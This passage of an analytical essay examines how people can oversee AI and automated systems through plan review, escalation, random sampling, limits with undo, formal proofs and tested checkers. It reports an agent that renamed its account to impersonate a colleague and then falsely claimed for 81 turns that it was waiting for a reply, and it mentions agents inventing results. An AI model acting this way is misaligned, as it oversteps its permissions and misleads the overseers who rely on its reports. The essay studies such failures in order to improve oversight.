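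The Tornado case shows the limits of this reply. The Patriot's designers had also decided in advance what counted as a missile, but their criteria were too broad for the war in which the army used the system. Advance control depends on someone checking such decisions against current conditions. The need for speed also doesn't justify every short review. Nothing in the officers' account suggests that the people on Lavender's lists posed a threat that required a decision within seconds. The pressure to review quickly came from the number of targets, which commanders could have reduced.

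Another objection is that a rule requiring human control may only supply somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to recover an aircraft whose instruments were giving confusing information.

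The Tempe crash is harder to classify. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some real control, but Uber had left emergency braking to her alone. One can think she deserved some blame and still find it odd that she alone faced a criminal charge.

Several states at the UN talks want human control partly so that courts can identify who is responsible. Panama said so in September, and Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, has described a concern that the laws of war bind states and individuals but not machines, as ThePrint reports. Elish's argument suggests that naming a responsible person could make matters worse if that person is whoever is nearest the controls.

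Tracing partly answers this objection because it looks for people who understood the system further up the chain, beyond the nearest operator. For the Tornado, it leads less to the crew, who had a minute to decide, than to the people who set the missile criteria and those who knew how badly electronic identification had performed in exercises. An organisation could still try to meet the condition on paper by making an operator sign a statement of responsibility. To prevent this, a rule would have to require that the signer know the system's error rate in conditions like the present ones and have the authority to refuse to use the system.

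## Moving human checks to plans, samples and limits

An officer with 20 seconds per name cannot judge each one properly, even with full authority to refuse. If a system produces more outputs than people can check one by one, its owner can slow it down or have people check something else, such as the plan before work starts, the cases the system escalates, a random sample of outputs, the limits it works within, or the finished result. Shneiderman's combination of high automation and high human control may depend on arrangements like these, because the machine still does nearly all the work.

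| What people check | What they can catch | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | A misunderstood goal, a poor method, a forbidden step | Mistakes and surprises during the work |
| Escalated cases | Errors in outputs that the system marks as doubtful | Confident errors |
| A random sample | A poor error rate, even among cases that nothing flagged | One rare error |
| Limits, with undo | Actions outside the limits | Bad work inside the limits, and harm that nobody can reverse |
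| The finished result | Whatever a test or proof covers | Whatever the test or specification leaves out |

### Reviewing the plan

Reviewing a plan takes little time and happens before the system has done anything someone would have to reverse. The plan can reveal that an agent has misunderstood the goal, chosen a bad data source or included a step the user would never allow. Users of Claude Code seem to take plan review seriously, since they reject plans far more often than single commands.

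Errors often start at the planning stage. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the original error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 37 runs it arose while the agents were taking on the task or deciding what to do, and in 34 while they were carrying out a step. Someone who read the plan could have caught at most those 37 errors, and probably fewer, because agents also revise their plans midway. In about a quarter of the runs, the original error was an invented fact or result, which a plan would seldom reveal.

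A plan may be more useful as a standard for judging the work later. Wang and colleagues estimate that a written contract fixing the goal and the permitted actions at the start could have exposed the error in 64 of the 95 runs, compared with 31 for human review. These estimates are rough, because an AI model made them by reading the logs and nobody reran the agents with the contracts in place.

### Interrupting instead of approving

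Once the work has started, a user can approve each step or let the agent run and interrupt it if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users approve fewer steps and interrupt more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Newer users interrupted 5% of turns (unbroken stretches of the agent's work), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

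Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but users who approve every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less reason to interrupt. Some of the rise in interruptions would therefore happen even if experienced users watched no more closely. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

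The study did not measure how many of the agent's errors users caught. In 32% of interruptions the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only while someone is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, long enough that the user may have stopped watching.

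### Cases the system escalates

Escalation sends reviewers the outputs that seem most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and escalates 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Reviewers then receive 80 + 495 = 575 cases instead of 10,000, and 20 errors are released unreviewed. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a program that screens drafts before a fuller review, identifies such missed errors as the main risk because the reviewer never has a chance to correct them.

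Most of the 575 cases are false alarms, so the reviewers still face the railway inspector's problem on a smaller scale. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with overseeing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

How well escalation works depends on whether a system reports low confidence in the answers it gets wrong, and its accuracy is a poor guide to that. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to report its confidence in its answer. A clinician would review any answer below a confidence threshold, which the researchers chose for each system using half the cases and tested on the other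 half.

GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the first half correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%, so they would rank about equally on accuracy. To reach 76% reliability with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more cleanly. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and the researchers found no usable threshold for it other than sending every case to a person.

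The comparison is only approximate because both systems overshot the target by several points. This happened partly because a threshold can be set only at a confidence level that the system outputs. Chatrath and colleagues warn against ranking systems by how much review they need at a single target.

The published figures also imply that about 43 of the 264 test answers that Sonnet 5's threshold let through without review were wrong. A hospital might accept this error rate in a retrospective audit, but surely not in a system that prescribes drugs.

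No clinician took part in the experiment. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and GPT-5.4 would have missed the target if they were right less than about 80% of the time. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the 90% figure. Six clinicians who triaged patients from remote monitoring data later graded 20 of their own cases again, and on average they agreed with themselves 76% of the time. Any two of them agreed on about 60% of cases. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and triage is partly a matter of opinion, but sending a case to a person does not guarantee the right answer.

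Disagreement between AI reviewers, like stated confidence, can trigger a human check. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), several AI reviewers screened studies, and those they disagreed about went to people. This worked better than pairing people with a single AI reviewer, but took people somewhat longer. If all the AI reviewers make the same mistake about a study, they won't disagree, so it won't be sent to a person.

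An agent can also stop to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Random samples

Escalation misses confident errors, and a random sample can find some of them because the system has no say in which cases people see. The chance that a sample contains at least one error is

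1 − (1 − error rate)^(sample size)

If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 95%, of including at least one wrong output. The total number of outputs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 gives about the same chance for a system that makes a million decisions. At 30 seconds per output, checking the sample takes about two and a half hours.

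This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who misses half of them would need a sample of 598 for the same chance of noticing at least one. If a careful reviewer finds no errors among 299 outputs, the error rate is probably below 1%, but a rate just below 1% still means nearly 100 errors in every 10,000 outputs.

Finding one particular error is much harder. The railway's original classifier missed one defect among 9,781 unflagged track segments. The chance that a random sample includes that segment equals the share of segments sampled, so the inspector would have to look at 95% of them, or 9,292, for a 95% chance of including it. That would take about 77 hours. A sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including the defect. If the railway drew a new sample of that size every week and the defect stayed where it was, the inspector would take about 33 weeks on average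 to find it, and the rail might break before then.

Sampling can therefore show that a system is performing badly, but it offers little protection against a rare and catastrophic error. It suits the benefits office better than the railway. If the office wrongly refuses 1% of claims, a reviewer who samples refusals each month will soon find some of these mistakes, and the office can look for others with the same cause. The office can also sample more heavily where errors would be most harmful, as long as it allows for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

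Reviewers who check a sample rather than a stream of flags can also see outputs that the system treated as unremarkable. They have enough time to open the file, make an independent judgement and learn what ordinary cases look like.

### Limits and undo

Limits work even if nobody notices that something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A rule against editing user accounts would have stopped the renaming even if nobody was reading the log, though it would not have helped the agent find Turner.

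Someone must choose the limits and keep them up to date. A common way to limit an agent is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can reach only certain files and services. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Users who tire of the upkeep may remove the limits altogether, much as they switch off approval prompts.

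Ideally, an agent would ask permission only for actions that nobody could undo. In a study of agent use, Anthropic used Claude to estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public platform were irreversible, as when an agent emailed a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask permission about eight times, few enough for a person to consider each request properly. But Claude had limited context for the estimate, and agents that handle payments or correspondence will take irreversible actions much more often than average.

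Undoing an error also often requires more than restoring the agent to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Errors in real work would probably be harder to undo, because 92 of the 95 runs changed nothing in any shared or outside system. For example, an agent restored to a point before it made a payment may pay again.

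The railway could let the model in design C lower speed limits by itself but require human approval to raise them. This would guard against the model wrongly raising a limit, though it would cause some delays. It would not help when the model fails to detect a crack, because the harm then comes from leaving the limit unchanged.

### Tests and proofs of the finished result

People can also check what a system produced without examining how it did the work. This can work well in mathematics. In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and "linear time" means that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. In *I've been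 drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that AI generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual intervention. The researchers then carefully verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

The AI did most of the creative work, but the researchers could scrutinise the proof as thoroughly as if a colleague had written it, because a proof contains the evidence needed to check it, regardless of how it was found. The researchers also had the time and skill to check it, and they presumably acquired that skill by writing and checking proofs themselves. This again raises Bainbridge's question of whether the next generation will acquire the skill in the same way.

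For the same problem, a program can test one proposed tree by confirming that each unused link costs at least as much as every link on the tree's path between the same two points. If so, the tree is the cheapest possible, and nobody has to trust the algorithm that found it. But establishing that the algorithm works on every network, or that it always runs in linear time, takes a proof, however many such tests it passes.

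A correct proof can still be hard to follow. *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 6 Astra disproved a conjecture with very limited interaction, but that its argument was complicated and revealed no general technique. The researchers simplified it over many rounds, with some help from AI, until they could write a short version of the basic result from scratch. Human effort went into understanding the result and making it easier for others to check.

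Software can take over the line-by-line checking of proofs. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can verify every step. Aaronson notes that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of a conjecture related to P versus NP along with Lean versions, which certify the proofs more strictly than a journal normally would. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the intended theorem, but both are usually far shorter than the proof.

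Few operators have outputs that can be fully checked by formal proof. The railway could prove that its software never allows a speed above the written limit for a crack of a given length, but the proof would not show that the length was measured correctly. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair benefits decision or a good summary.

Ordinary software falls in between, because programmers can test it but rarely prove it correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests. This is risky if the agent also wrote the tests, because the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both the code and the tests.

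### Who checks the checker

Several of these arrangements rely on a program to select what people see or to approve actions in their place. One objection is that this only moves the problem, because operators who could not scrutinise the agent are unlikely to do better with the program that checks it. A second program could check the first, but would itself need a third to check it.

Data on Anthropic's automated check of Claude Code's commands partly supports the objection. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, another model graded the harm, so anyone who distrusts automated checkers has reason to distrust this evidence too. Users were also not randomly assigned to the two modes.

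The best reply is that a checker can be much easier to test than the system it checks. An agent may do almost anything, but its checker repeats the same narrow task each time. Testers can give it thousands of cases with known answers, which they could not do with every user who clicks "approve". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the checker with synthetic attacks, some of which it never showed to Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

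The regress practically stops with formal proofs. Lean uses a small core program to verify each step, and experts can study that program once and then use it for any number of proofs.

In other cases, the reply only partly succeeds. A checker may miss more of an agent's own mistakes than its miss rate on planted attacks suggests, especially if the two were trained similarly and share blind spots. Wang and colleagues cite findings that a checker with the same information as the agent adds little. In 68 of their 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. A separate checker would be most useful if it looked for that neglected evidence.

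The test results also go out of date, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends repeating the evaluation whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That seems right, because a 7% miss rate is tolerable for a command that someone can undo but too high for one that could erase a hospital's records.

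### Keeping people able to check

All of these checks need someone who can recognise an error. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to preserve that ability, including deliberate friction, planted errors, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They draw on earlier research but did not test these methods together, and the evidence varies from method to method.

Friction makes people think before they can accept an output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of it with 199 people: deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion, waiting for the suggestion, and having to ask for it. Participants relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which may discourage companies from adopting them. Approval prompts are also a form of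 friction, and their record suggests that friction stops working when people face it dozens of times a day.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer has mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded their own view beforehand agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, but still abandoned some correct answers. Judging first takes as long as doing the task, so it is practical for a few hundred sampled cases but not for every output.

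The evidence for planted errors is stronger, at least for visual search. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people looking for a target in cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments (2007), short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. The practice mainly made them more willing to report a target, so an organisation that uses it should expect more false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

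A flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) supports rotation. Participants who had been monitoring an automated engine display did the job by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than people who had only monitored. The experiment covered only hours, so it is evidence about attention more than lasting skill.

Lasting skill depends on what people practise. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their manual flying had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. A track inspector might likewise benefit more from working out what is wrong with an unfamiliar piece of rail than from walking a set route.

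Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to have no stake in the output they approve, and employers to drop targets that reward volume. They also propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, which could reveal fatigue before an error does. They acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that any such measure loses value once people work to satisfy it. For example, a caseworker who knows that the agency counts minutes per file can leave a file open without reading it.
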